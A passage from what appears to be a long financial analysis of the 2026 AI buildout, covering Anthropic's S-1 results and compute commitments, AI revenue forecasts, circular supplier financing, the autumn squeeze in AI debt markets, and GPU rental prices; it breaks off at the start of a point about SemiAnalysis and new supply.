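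Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It mainly blamed computing capacity bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year deals. The loss included a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, without which the company would have made an operating profit. Excluding both that charge and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent.

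In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. But Sacra estimates that annualised revenue rose only 23 percent in about three months, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October.

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Sacra adds that Anthropic expects to pay about $448 billion before 2031 and nearly all the rest by 2045.

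The total is less alarming when spread over those dates. Anthropic would pay an average of $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. At the third quarter's ratio of revenue to compute costs, it would need about $200 billion in yearly revenue, two and a half times October's rate. Revenue would reach that level by mid-2029 if it grew about 40 percent a year.

That is slow by Anthropic's standards, but it isn't guaranteed. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time. Sacra puts contracted revenue for services not yet delivered at only $13.8 billion. But Anthropic has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to make the next year's payments twice over.

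The $895 billion figure is also less exact than it looks. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $214 billion of it is conditional or comes with a right to terminate, while *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside the total.

Shareholders need much more than $200 billion a year in revenue. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculates that Anthropic needs revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify the $965 billion valuation at which it raised money in May. With less revenue, Anthropic could meet all its commitments and still be a poor investment at that valuation.

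OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had barely changed in two months, according to The Wall Street Journal. Many outlets had reported $70 billion in September, but Axios reported in October that this figure counted sales through partners in full. Anthropic also counts partner sales in full, so comparing its $80 billion with OpenAI's $50 billion overstates the gap between them.

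Much of the cloud companies' order backlog consists of spending commitments from AI labs. These signed contracts are evidence of demand, but the cloud companies will collect the money only if the labs' sales keep growing. At the end of 2025 Microsoft reported a backlog of about $625 billion, Amazon $244 billion and Google $240 billion. Their cloud businesses were also growing fast, by 39 percent a year at Microsoft's Azure, 24 percent at Amazon and 48 percent at Google. But OpenAI alone accounted for about 45 percent of Microsoft's backlog, and Sacra lists a commitment by Anthropic to spend at least $121 billion on hosting by Google.

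### Will the revenue come?

The most pessimistic well-known estimate comes from the research firm Gartner (2026). It calculates that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return. It expects them to get no more than $3.6 trillion, a shortfall of at least $4.9 trillion.

*The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects $7.5 trillion of AI capex from 2025 through 2030 and total AI revenue of $4.4 trillion "by 2030", of which at most 30 percent goes to pay for the infrastructure. Since $3.6 trillion is 30 percent of $12 trillion, the $4.4 trillion is presumably revenue for 2030 alone.

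Most of the gap seems to come from timing. The required $8.5 trillion exceeds the $7.5 trillion of capex, so Gartner apparently expects owners to recover all of their spending by the end of 2030, including the cost of chips installed that year. Those chips should earn money until about 2035, and the buildings for longer.

The required revenue falls a lot if owners pay for chips over five years and buildings over fifteen. If three-quarters of the money goes to chips, the return is 12 percent, and spending rises steadily to nearly $2 trillion in 2030, the payments due by the end of 2030 total about $4.7 trillion, including electricity and staff. That leaves a gap of about $1.1 trillion.

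By the start of 2031 the payments would be running at $1.9 trillion a year, still far more than 30 percent of $4.4 trillion, which is $1.3 trillion. Unless revenue grew quickly after 2030, owners would have to accept a lower return or write off some of what they had built.

Gartner's 30 percent matters as much as its revenue forecast. Each additional 10 percentage points adds $1.2 trillion through 2030, enough to close the smaller gap. Anthropic spent 58 percent of its third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure. Companies that sell software built on its models spend a much smaller share, so the average could well be between 30 and 58 percent.

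Part of Gartner's forecast already looks too low. Gartner expects customers to spend $66 billion on rented AI computing in 2027, according to *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026). Anthropic alone has committed $70 billion for the year to September 2027. Some of that is for chip leases, which Gartner may count elsewhere, but Anthropic is only one customer. Gartner also uses this forecast to predict that over 80 percent of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030, so that prediction deserves some doubt too.

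Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction, starting from the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle and inferring what their managers must expect to earn from it. In their model, the $155 billion the five companies spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies owned 155/0.25 = $620 billion of it.

From 2024 through 2027 the same companies will spend about $2,452 billion, on the paper's estimates. Let g be the factor by which their stock of equipment grows, K₀ the original stock and δ the share that wears out each year. The model puts all the growth in the first year, so the spending over four years is

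K₀ × (δ + g − 1 + 3δg)

The first term replaces old equipment in the first year, g − 1 pays for the expansion, and 3δg replaces equipment in the other three years. Setting this equal to $2,452 billion gives

g = (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.7

In the model, companies buy equipment in proportion to how productive they expect it to be, so their managers must believe that the AI sector has become 2.7 times as productive. The sector's annual output would grow from $870 billion to $2.34 trillion. The owners of the equipment would receive about a third of the increase, or roughly $490 billion a year.

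The result doesn't depend much on how long chips last. With a life of three years, g is about 3.0, and with seven years it is about 2.2. It depends more on whether managers are right, which the method can't test. Wachter and Wachter say that the investment may be a bubble, like the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s. The five companies may also be planning for market shares that they can't all have. In the paper's separate estimates for each company, the implied factor ranges from 2.0 at Amazon to 6.1 at Oracle.

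The 2027 estimates are also partly circular as evidence of demand. The paper bases its $285 billion estimate for Amazon partly on the company's promises to supply 2 GW of chips to OpenAI and 5 GW to Anthropic, so Amazon's apparent confidence in demand partly reflects its confidence in those two customers.

Gartner and the Wachters disagree less than they seem to. Gartner's $3.6 trillion averages $600 billion a year, more than the extra $490 billion that would justify spending through 2027. Even on Gartner's revenue forecast, the chips bought so far could probably pay for themselves. Gartner's warning mostly concerns the roughly $5 trillion it expects companies to spend from 2028 to 2030, and they can still cancel much of that.

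Some past forecasts of AI revenue were too low, which is a reason to expect more revenue than Gartner does. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered wildly aggressive, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion a year at that point.

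Revenue was also the only forecast where Todd thought he might have been too optimistic. His median for the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which now looks unattainable given that Anthropic was at $80 billion in October and OpenAI at $50 billion in November. The superforecasters' estimate of $90 billion was still much too low.

This record is a good reason not to assume that AI revenue will disappoint, but it covers a period when the labs were small. Doubling from $10 billion takes far fewer new customers than doubling from $80 billion. Forecasters who learned from 2026 to expect tenfold growth could easily overestimate revenue in 2027.

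### More compute, more sales, more money

Revenue also depends on compute, because a lab can't sell answers without the chips to produce them. If customers are waiting, more chips bring more sales, and those sales help the lab raise money to buy the next ones.

Buying too much is dangerous, though. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against it, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while. On the figures above, a gigawatt that nobody used would cost $11 billion a year, enough to wipe out Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which was about $10 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Being a gigawatt short would mean turning away about $19 billion of sales.

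Customers who can't get enough from one lab may go to another. When Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its limits. A shortage at one lab can therefore make demand for its products look weak while the industry as a whole loses little.

If every lab is short of compute, lenders can underestimate demand across the whole market. Suppose customers would pay a lab $100 billion a year, but it has compute for only $80 billion of sales. It would report $80 billion in revenue and almost no growth until another data centre opened. A cautious lender might conclude that demand has levelled off and finance enough capacity for only $90 billion of sales, leaving the lab still short of compute the following year.

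Something like this may have contributed to Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, about half of its compute and infrastructure costs. Anthropic would not have bought that much at high prices if it had spare capacity. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, but they explain little of the slowdown. Growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent, and would still have fallen to 52 percent without them. None of this shows how much more Anthropic could have sold with unlimited compute.

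Lower prices increase demand for compute. According to the summary of Exponential View's report, a 10 percent cut in the price of AI output raises usage by 12 to 18 percent. Revenue then rises by only 1 to 6 percent. At the low end, a lab would need 12 percent more compute to earn perhaps 1 percent more revenue, unless its models became more efficient. That makes little sense when chips are scarce.

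Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that a late data centre hurts both growth and profit margins. Anthropic has been filling the resulting gaps in capacity partly through SpaceX, whose capacity will cost about $3.1 billion a month once fully delivered. Cape Fear Advisors says either side can end the two SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for the first and March 2027 for the second. Some of the capacity meant to replace them depends on other companies raising money first. If they can't, Anthropic will be short of compute despite having plenty of cash, and outsiders could easily mistake this for a shortage of chips.

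### When suppliers fund their customers

Some of the labs' money comes from the companies that sell them compute. Cloud companies, some of which also sell Anthropic capacity, provided $15 billion of the $65 billion it raised in May 2026, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026). Amazon had earlier invested $8 billion through notes that convert into shares, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute.

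Critics call these deals circular because the money returns to the supplier as sales. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and owns shares in the lab, but has no more cash than before. The deal inflates demand if the lab's customers don't pay enough to cover the cost of the chips, because the chipmaker has then in effect bought its own chips. If they do pay enough, the chipmaker has made an ordinary investment and delivered it as hardware.

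So far Anthropic's customers have covered its costs. In the first nine months of 2026 they paid $33.2 billion, compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion, and Sacra puts operating cash flow at $6.6 billion. The $15 billion from cloud companies is less than 2 percent of Anthropic's spending commitments. OpenAI is more worrying because it still spends more than it earns and needs investors to cover the difference. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion, and both companies also sell it computing.

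Guarantees such as Broadcom's only transfer risk. They may lead to more loans and therefore more orders, but a guarantee by itself doesn't create false demand, because the customer still has to make every payment.

Nvidia has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity, which reassures CoreWeave's lenders and costs Nvidia nothing as long as CoreWeave fills its data centres. If customers leave, however, Nvidia will be renting its own chips, and some of its past sales will have depended on its own promise. Much of that risk comes from one customer, Microsoft, which Schmedders notes provided about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025.

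A supplier has the strongest reason to fund customers when it has too few of them. At a gross margin of 75 percent, chips that sell for $10 billion cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to make. Supplying those chips to a customer it has funded costs Nvidia $10 billion during a shortage, because another buyer would have paid cash, but only $2.5 billion during a glut. The telecom equipment maker Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion of financing by 2000, shortly before many of them went bankrupt.

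The deals of 2026 are less suspicious, because chips were scarce and Nvidia could have sold them anyway. Nvidia probably wanted to keep neoclouds and labs in business as customers other than the hyperscalers, which design their own chips. More such deals would be a much worse sign if they came while the queue for chips was shrinking.

Circular financing also makes a slump more dangerous for suppliers, and Aldasoro and colleagues list it among the ways that losses could spread. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, a supplier would lose new orders just as its shares in customers fell in value and lenders called on its guarantees.

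## What happens when lenders pull back

Companies issued $113 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures cited by Mills (2026) in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*. June was unusually busy, so the comparison exaggerates the fall. By early December the year's total had passed $500 billion, according to 中财网's *AI债务抛售加剧* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters analysis. If both counts cover the same kinds of debt, companies issued an average of about $45 billion a month, and September's total was about half that.

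Some builders still borrowed easily that autumn, while others faced rates of 16 percent or gave up on borrowing. Whether this slows the buildout depends on which builders lost credit and whether a richer company wanted the same chips.

### How a squeeze spreads

A squeeze usually starts with a fall in the price of bonds that investors already own. In June CoreWeave sold bonds that pay 9.625 percent interest and mature in 2032. By mid-October they were trading at 77 cents on the dollar, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL, *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*. A buyer at that price earns about 16 percent a year if CoreWeave repays in full, with 12.5 percent coming from interest and the rest from getting back $100 for every $77 paid.

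CoreWeave's payments on those bonds stay the same. But anyone it asks for a new unsecured loan could buy the old bonds instead, so it would have to offer about 16 percent too.

Buyers may then hold back because they expect better terms later. An investor at MetLife told reporters that banks were happy to sell each new deal at a higher yield, which lowers the price of the bonds investors have just bought, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增* (2026). JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to offer a bigger discount and more interest to sell a $5 billion loan for the neocloud Volta, which raised the loan's yield above 11 percent.

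Banks run out of lending capacity next. They usually sell most of a large loan to funds, or pay insurers to take some of the risk, and then lend again. The head of technology lending at a large European bank said that this could take five months and that the bank was close to its limit. For example, a bank that will hold at most $10 billion of data-centre loans can lend $60 billion a year if it passes each one on after two months. If that takes five months, it can lend only $24 billion a year, even if its managers are as optimistic about AI as before.

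Developers that can't borrow build more slowly, and they may lose their customer because of the delay. According to 金融界's sources, one hedge fund said it had rejected a data-centre deal because a party to the contract could leave if the project ran more than three months late. A lawyer had seen similar deals with a limit of 180 days. A developer that loses its customer will find it even harder to get the next loan.

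Chip orders suffer last, because a chipmaker loses sales only when the queue of other buyers runs out.

### The autumn of 2026

In September, investors were cautious about AI bonds, even from highly rated companies, but bid eagerly for bonds from banks and industrial firms (Reuters, *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, 2026). CleanSpark, which is developing a data centre for Meta, had to make big concessions to get financing, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

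Oracle then alarmed lenders by sending a force majeure notice about a huge campus in New Mexico. Such a notice claims that events outside a company's control excuse it from its obligations. Oracle wanted to postpone payments if the project was late. Investors marked down the campus's bank loans, about $18 billion in total.

On 14 October CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5 percent and the yield on its bonds passed 15 percent. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, could not attribute these moves to any one cause. A high inflation figure that morning had briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.3 percent, so some of the rise in AI borrowing costs came from higher interest rates for all borrowers.

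Spreads remove that effect. Reuters compared 110 bonds in early December, and *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (The News International, 2026) and 中财网 reported the results. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| Borrower | Median rise in spread over three months, basis points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
| Chipmakers | 30 |
| Data-centre projects | 118 |
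| Oracle | 178 |
| Neoclouds such as CoreWeave | 557 |

Raising the interest rate on $10.6 billion of building debt by 118 basis points adds about $125 million a year. That is roughly 1 percent of the yearly cost of a gigawatt, so it would not stop a project with a good tenant. Adding 557 basis points to the rate on a whole gigawatt's debt would cost about $2.5 billion in the first year, enough to use up most of a neocloud's profit.

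Several companies couldn't raise money on terms they would accept:

- SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, put its share sale on hold. It had hoped for a valuation of $50 billion but needs $174 billion to deliver its contracts, mostly with OpenAI, and hasn't completed a single data centre, according to Financial Times reporting that Parekh cites.
- Firmus, an Australian data-centre company with backing from Nvidia, shelved a share sale that had sought a valuation of more than $30 billion.
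- Nebius, a neocloud, considered a high-yield bond in September and dropped the idea in October. It then got a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup.

Nebius's chief executive said the company had raised perhaps 20 percent of the roughly $250 billion that its planned 5 GW would cost. The Citigroup loan covers less than 2 percent of the remainder.

Pimco added to the pressure by selling half of its Meta and Oracle data-centre debt, at a profit according to Schmedders. Other investors had to absorb roughly $14 billion of old AI debt, equal to well over half of the new AI debt issued in September.

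At the end of October the rating agency S&P kept Meta's AA- rating but changed its outlook from stable to negative, which means it may cut the rating within two years. S&P forecast that Meta's capex would rise from $140 billion in 2026 to over $225 billion in 2027, and that its debt could grow from about 0.1 times yearly earnings to more than 1 times, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). It also thought Meta had fewer ways than its peers to earn money from AI. A one-notch cut would still leave Meta a very safe borrower.

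The most worrying report came on 9 November, in Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). Some banks that had recently competed to fund AI deals were now reluctant, even when Google or Anthropic guaranteed the debt. Lenders were also checking whether projects could survive a recession and when big customers could cancel. Guarantees had been the main answer to credit rationing, so it would be serious if lenders lost faith in them. But the claim came from two unnamed people, a few days after the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost $2.5 trillion of value in one day.

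### What default insurance implies

Investors can insure a bond with a credit default swap. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. In mid-October the fee for Oracle reached a record 288 basis points, or $2.88 a year for every $100 of bonds. It was 424 for SoftBank and 1,117 for CoreWeave.

These fees can be turned into rough chances of default. Let s be the yearly fee, R the share that bondholders recover after a default, and λ the chance of default per year. The seller expects to pay out λ(1 − R) a year, so a fair fee is s = λ(1 − R). The chance of at least one default within five years is then

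P = 1 − exp(−5s/(1 − R))

Assuming, as is usual, that bondholders recover 40 percent, the implied chance of default is about 61 percent for CoreWeave and 21 percent for Oracle. 董, in *Coreweave是否会引爆美国垃圾债市场？*, gives 63 percent for CoreWeave. If bondholders recovered only 20 percent, the same fee for CoreWeave would imply a 50 percent chance.

The true chances are probably lower. Sellers charge extra for taking the risk, and banks with large loans to Oracle buy protection to reduce their exposure, which raises the fee even if they have learned nothing new about Oracle. CoreWeave also had $15.5 billion of cash and available credit at the end of June, so it wasn't about to run out of money.

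### Who pays the rent

Lenders treated data centres differently depending on the tenant. 董 reports Morgan Stanley's figures for 20 high-yield bonds, each financing a site with one main source of rent. Together they raised $45.6 billion for about 4.1 GW. On 28 September, the average spread was about 150 basis points where Amazon was the tenant, 195 where Google supported Fluidstack's rent, and about 400 where CoreWeave was the tenant.

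董 concludes that the only difference was the name on the lease, but some of the individual bonds in the same article suggest otherwise.

| Bond | Tenant | Last part of the site due | Spread, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Digital, North Dakota | CoreWeave | October 2026 | 218 |
| Galaxy, Texas | CoreWeave | March 2028 | 559 |
| Zenith Arc, Oklahoma | Jane Street, a trading firm | October 2028 | 599 |

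The interest rate on a building's debt depends heavily on both the tenant and the chance that the building will be late. The two CoreWeave landlords borrow at rates 341 basis points apart, a wider gap than the one between the averages for CoreWeave and Google. Lenders to the unfinished site have to worry about both construction and whether CoreWeave will still be able to pay in 2028. Similarly, bonds for buildings that Oracle rents paid about 2 percentage points more than Oracle's own bonds.

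The same company can also borrow at very different rates. In early December, neocloud bonds such as CoreWeave's yielded about 17.5 percent. Yet CoreWeave had told investors to expect 7 to 7.5 percent on its next loan for chips, according to *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That loan is tied to a contract with Meta, whose payments go first to the lenders.

Secured loans like this make CoreWeave's other bonds riskier, because they give the lenders first claim on the best contracts. Repayment of the loans also depends on CoreWeave delivering the computers on time. If it doesn't, Meta may not have to pay, however good Meta's credit is.

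CoreWeave says it will avoid expensive unsecured borrowing. Deutsche Bank expected the company to spend about $45 billion over the next twelve months and take in about $10 billion from operations, leaving $35 billion to raise. Borrowing half of that at 16 percent would cost $2.8 billion a year in interest, more than the $2.5 billion a year it would cost to borrow all of it at 7.25 percent.

CoreWeave's new loan should cover more than 90 percent of its spending on the Meta contract. If it could borrow 90 percent of the cost of everything it builds, it would have more than enough money. At 70 percent, the share of chip costs that a loan in August covered, it would be $3.5 billion short even before repaying any older loans.

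### Leases that outlast the customers

CoreWeave signs leases of 15 years or more for its buildings but rents out the computers inside for much shorter periods, The New York Times reported in October. Some investors compare it to WeWork, the office company that took long leases, rented out desks by the month and went bankrupt in 2023. CoreWeave rejects the comparison. Its customers sign for longer than WeWork's did, usually four to six years, and have to pay whether or not they use the computers.

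The danger comes when those contracts end. Suppose a neocloud rents a one-gigawatt building at $1.8 billion a year for 15 years, and a customer pays it $13 billion a year for the first five. When the customer's contract ends, the neocloud has five-year-old chips and still owes $18 billion in rent over the next decade.

If the market price of computing has fallen by 30 percent a year, the old chips now bring in about $2.2 billion a year. Electricity and staff cost $1.1 billion and rent costs $1.8 billion, so the neocloud loses about $700 million a year. If prices have fallen by only 15 percent a year, it makes a profit of nearly $3 billion. To do much better, it has to buy new chips, which means asking lenders for about another $30 billion.

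The landlord's lenders share this risk. On a 15-year building loan at 7 percent, the landlord has repaid less than a quarter of the debt after five years and still owes about $8.2 billion per gigawatt. The landlord could find another tenant if powered buildings are still scarce. The investment firm KKR doubts that this will always be possible, and avoids remote sites because they would be hard to reuse.

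Chip loans can have the same problem. CoreWeave's five-year, $2.6 billion loan from August outlasts the average customer contract behind it by about two years, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). With equal yearly payments at 9 percent interest, CoreWeave would still owe about $1.2 billion when the contracts ended, roughly a third of what the chips cost. CoreWeave itself has guaranteed the loan, but that guarantee would be worth least if many of its customers left at once.

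### When lost credit reduces building

Suppose that chipmakers can supply 10 GW in a year. Hyperscalers want 8 GW and can pay for it, and neoclouds want 5 GW. Let C be the chip supply, H what hyperscalers want, and N what neoclouds can finance. The amount built is

Q = min(C, H + N)

In the table, chipmakers fill the same share of every order when they can't fill them all.

| Neoclouds can finance | Hyperscalers get | Neoclouds get | Total |
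|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 6.2 GW | 3.8 GW | 10 GW |
| 3 GW | 7.3 GW | 2.7 GW | 10 GW |
| 2 GW | 8 GW | 2 GW | 10 GW |
| 1 GW | 8 GW | 1 GW | 9 GW |
| none | 8 GW | none | 8 GW |

Neoclouds can lose credit for up to 3 GW of computing without reducing the total amount built. Up to that point, only the ownership of the computing changes, although the neoclouds may go bankrupt. Beyond 3 GW, each additional gigawatt that loses credit reduces the total by one gigawatt.

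Those first 3 GW match the low end of an analyst's estimate, put to TSMC in July, that demand for its newest processes was 30 to 50 percent above supply. If customers had padded their orders and actually wanted only 11 GW in this example, output would fall once neoclouds lost credit for more than 1 GW.

Neoclouds also build for hyperscalers, as CoreWeave does for Microsoft. If 3 of the neoclouds' 5 GW were for hyperscalers and the neoclouds failed, the hyperscalers might buy those chips themselves. They would then want 11 GW, and the total would stay at 10 GW even with no neoclouds left.

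A shortage of powered sites, however, could keep hyperscalers from using more chips. If they had room for only 7 GW, they would also have to take over the neoclouds' buildings, many of which are unfinished. Chips are easy to transfer, but moving a lease, a grid connection and a half-built hall to a new owner could take many months.

### Did capacity change hands?

By December lenders were favouring stronger borrowers. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the year's loans for AI hardware and equipment. CoreWeave paid about 7 percent on a loan tied to its contract with Meta. SpaceX, which rents computing to Anthropic, paid 8.28 percent on a chip lease worth up to $51.3 billion, enough for more than a gigawatt of computing at the price of Anthropic's TPUs. The developer Fermi paid between 12.3 and 16.9 percent.

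Weaker companies were still waiting for backing. A $3.1 billion loan for ZanKore depended on Nvidia agreeing to buy any capacity ZanKore couldn't sell, and the terms weren't settled. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and plans for nearly 500,000. Anthropic can leave its $45 billion deal with Nscale if a large project in West Virginia is late.

This is only indirect evidence of a transfer, because chipmakers don't publish which customer gets which chips. The clearest evidence would be a chipmaker taking back chips a neocloud had ordered and selling them to a hyperscaler, much as Nvidia redirected factory capacity when its sales to China stalled in March. The loans and leases might also have happened anyway.

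Chip buyers showed little sign of cancelling orders en masse. ASML reported strong orders in the same week that CoreWeave's shares collapsed, and Nvidia's supply commitments kept rising. But many of the chips Nvidia delivered by October had been in production since the spring, and buyers had often secured the money for them before lenders became nervous. If neoclouds cut their orders in November, deliveries might not fall until mid-2027.

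### Contagion or a pause

The argument for contagion is that so few companies back the debt. CoreWeave's rent supports seven of the 20 bonds on Morgan Stanley's list, worth $14.1 billion. If each tenant has a 10 percent chance of failing, an investor who lends to seven projects has a one in ten chance of seeing all seven fail when they share a tenant, compared with one in ten million when they have seven independent tenants.

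Schmedders argues that losses could spread even if nobody defaults. If a few technology giants cut their spending, investors would lower the value of many bonds, shares and loans at once, and lenders would become less willing to refinance old projects. Tucker Roberts of the trading firm Citadel Securities sees a related problem, which is that there may be enough strong companies to guarantee debt but too few buyers who want still more debt that depends on the same companies. Bond investors already charge Broadcom more than other chipmakers because it has guaranteed so many customers' leases.

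Oracle could spread the trouble to safer parts of the market. Its BBB rating is near the bottom of investment grade, and many funds and insurers are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds. If Oracle lost that status, they would have to sell, and its borrowing costs would rise just as it needed money for OpenAI's data centres. Deutsche Bank warned that fear of such a downgrade could become self-fulfilling.

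The European Central Bank was more measured in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November. It judged that euro-area banks had no material direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, but could still suffer through their close links with investment funds and other non-banks that hold them. It also warned that circular financing makes real demand hard to measure. These warnings concern financial stability, and a loss that banks can easily absorb could still be large enough to stop many data centres.

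Morgan Stanley disagreed, describing the slowdown as a pause rather than a retreat in the title of a monthly report. It thought good high-yield bonds would be attractive once interest rates settled. 董 objects that rates were still rising and that many of the bonds were not good, which was a fair objection in October. Rich Privorotsky of Goldman Sachs thought investors had overreacted in places. He accepted that financing was limiting some builders but didn't think this changed the underlying demand.

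Later events mostly support Morgan Stanley. Technology giants raised tens of billions of dollars in the last week of October alone. In early December CoreWeave set terms on a six-year, $4.3 billion loan for its Meta contract, and lenders offered more than $8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). Banks had reportedly begun to doubt even Google's backing a month earlier.

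The squeeze still had not ended. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded more in December than in October, and developers without a well-known tenant were unlikely to borrow cheaply. Goldman expects hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, up from $250 billion in 2026. Many of the funds and insurers that lend to neoclouds will buy that debt too, so they may have less money left for neoclouds that year even if they become no more worried about AI.

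## What prices, margins and orders say about where the shortage lies

A chip shortage should raise rents and leave nothing unsold, while a shortage of money should leave sellers looking for buyers. For most of 2026, rents and orders were consistent with a chip shortage, but by early December the market had some features of both shortages.

### Why old chips should get cheaper

Cloud companies rent out accelerators by the hour, and Nvidia's H100 has the longest price record. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) reports in *The AI Bullwhip* that the price of renting one without a long contract passed $9 an hour in early 2023. Companies that ordered their own waited eight to eleven months. By early 2024 the wait had fallen to three or four months, and by the end of that year many providers charged only $2 to $3 an hour. The price of a one-year contract was lowest in October 2025 and had risen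 about 38 percent by August 2026, according to *AI infrastructure supply and demand*.

The rent for an old chip normally falls because newer chips do the same work for less money. If a new chip does k times as much work per hour and rents for p dollars an hour, nobody should pay more than p/k an hour for the old one. Performance per dollar is improving 1.4-fold a year, so the old chip's rent should drop by about 29 percent a year.

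On that trend, an H100 that rented for $2.50 an hour at the end of 2024 should have rented for about $1.40 by October 2026. Deals that month averaged $2.74, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Renters were paying about twice the trend price, presumably because they couldn't get enough of the newer chips.

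CNAS also reported in May that the H100 rented for more than it had several years earlier. The price was higher than some past prices, but not the $9 peak in 2023.

The rent for an old chip includes the powered site it runs in, so a shortage of those sites could also raise the rent. But if power were the main limit, owners would want to replace old chips with new ones that earn more from the same electricity. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* gives yearly revenue per gigawatt of about $18 billion for the H100's generation and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Replacing a gigawatt of the older chips would add about $22 billion a year in revenue. The new chips would cost about $8 billion a year to finance, so the swap would be profitable even if the added revenue were half as large.

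Yet CoreWeave has rented out chips that date from 2020 on a contract that runs into 2029. Old chips stay in use partly because of existing contracts and the cost of installing liquid cooling, but owners would probably retire more of them if new chips were easy to get.

### The price of having chips now

How much a megawatt of chips earns depends heavily on how long the customer commits. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, collected these prices in October:

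| Customer's commitment | Millions of dollars per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months (CoreWeave) | about 40 |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period (SpaceX, HSBC's estimate) | 22 to 50 |
| 3 years (IREN, a neocloud) | over 20 |
| 5 years (IREN and Nscale) | 9.7 to 18.7 |

By the earlier estimate, a megawatt costs about $11 million a year to own and run on good credit terms. Short contracts bring in more than three times that, and the best five-year contract about 1.7 times. (The lowest five-year price is from a contract that IREN signed with Microsoft in late 2025, when chips were easier to get.)

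If the market rent started at $40 million and fell by 40 percent a year, it would average about $18.5 million over five years, close to the best of the long contracts. Customers and owners therefore seem to expect the shortage to ease fairly quickly. They probably expect rents to fall by less than 40 percent a year, though, because owners accept less money for a long contract that they can borrow against.

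Rent changes during 2026 fit the same expectation. The spot rent of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, was 28 percent higher in November than in May, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Rents on one-year contracts had risen 22 percent, and those on two-year contracts 14 percent.

### The fall in November

Contract rental prices for the B300 and GB300, Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, fell 10 percent in November. It was the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts, according to data from SemiAnalysis in 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026).

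Parekh (2026) reports in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that SpaceX had already cut the rent for small groups of its Blackwell chips from $15 or more an hour to between $10 and $12, about what its biggest customers pay. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, which are H100s with more memory. SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate of $6.53.

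That market rate is more than double the H100 price above, although the two chips do calculations at the same speed. The difference is too large for the extra memory to explain, so it must come partly from which deals each index includes. Changes within one index are more reliable than comparisons between the two.

SemiAnalysis attributes the fall in rents to new supply:

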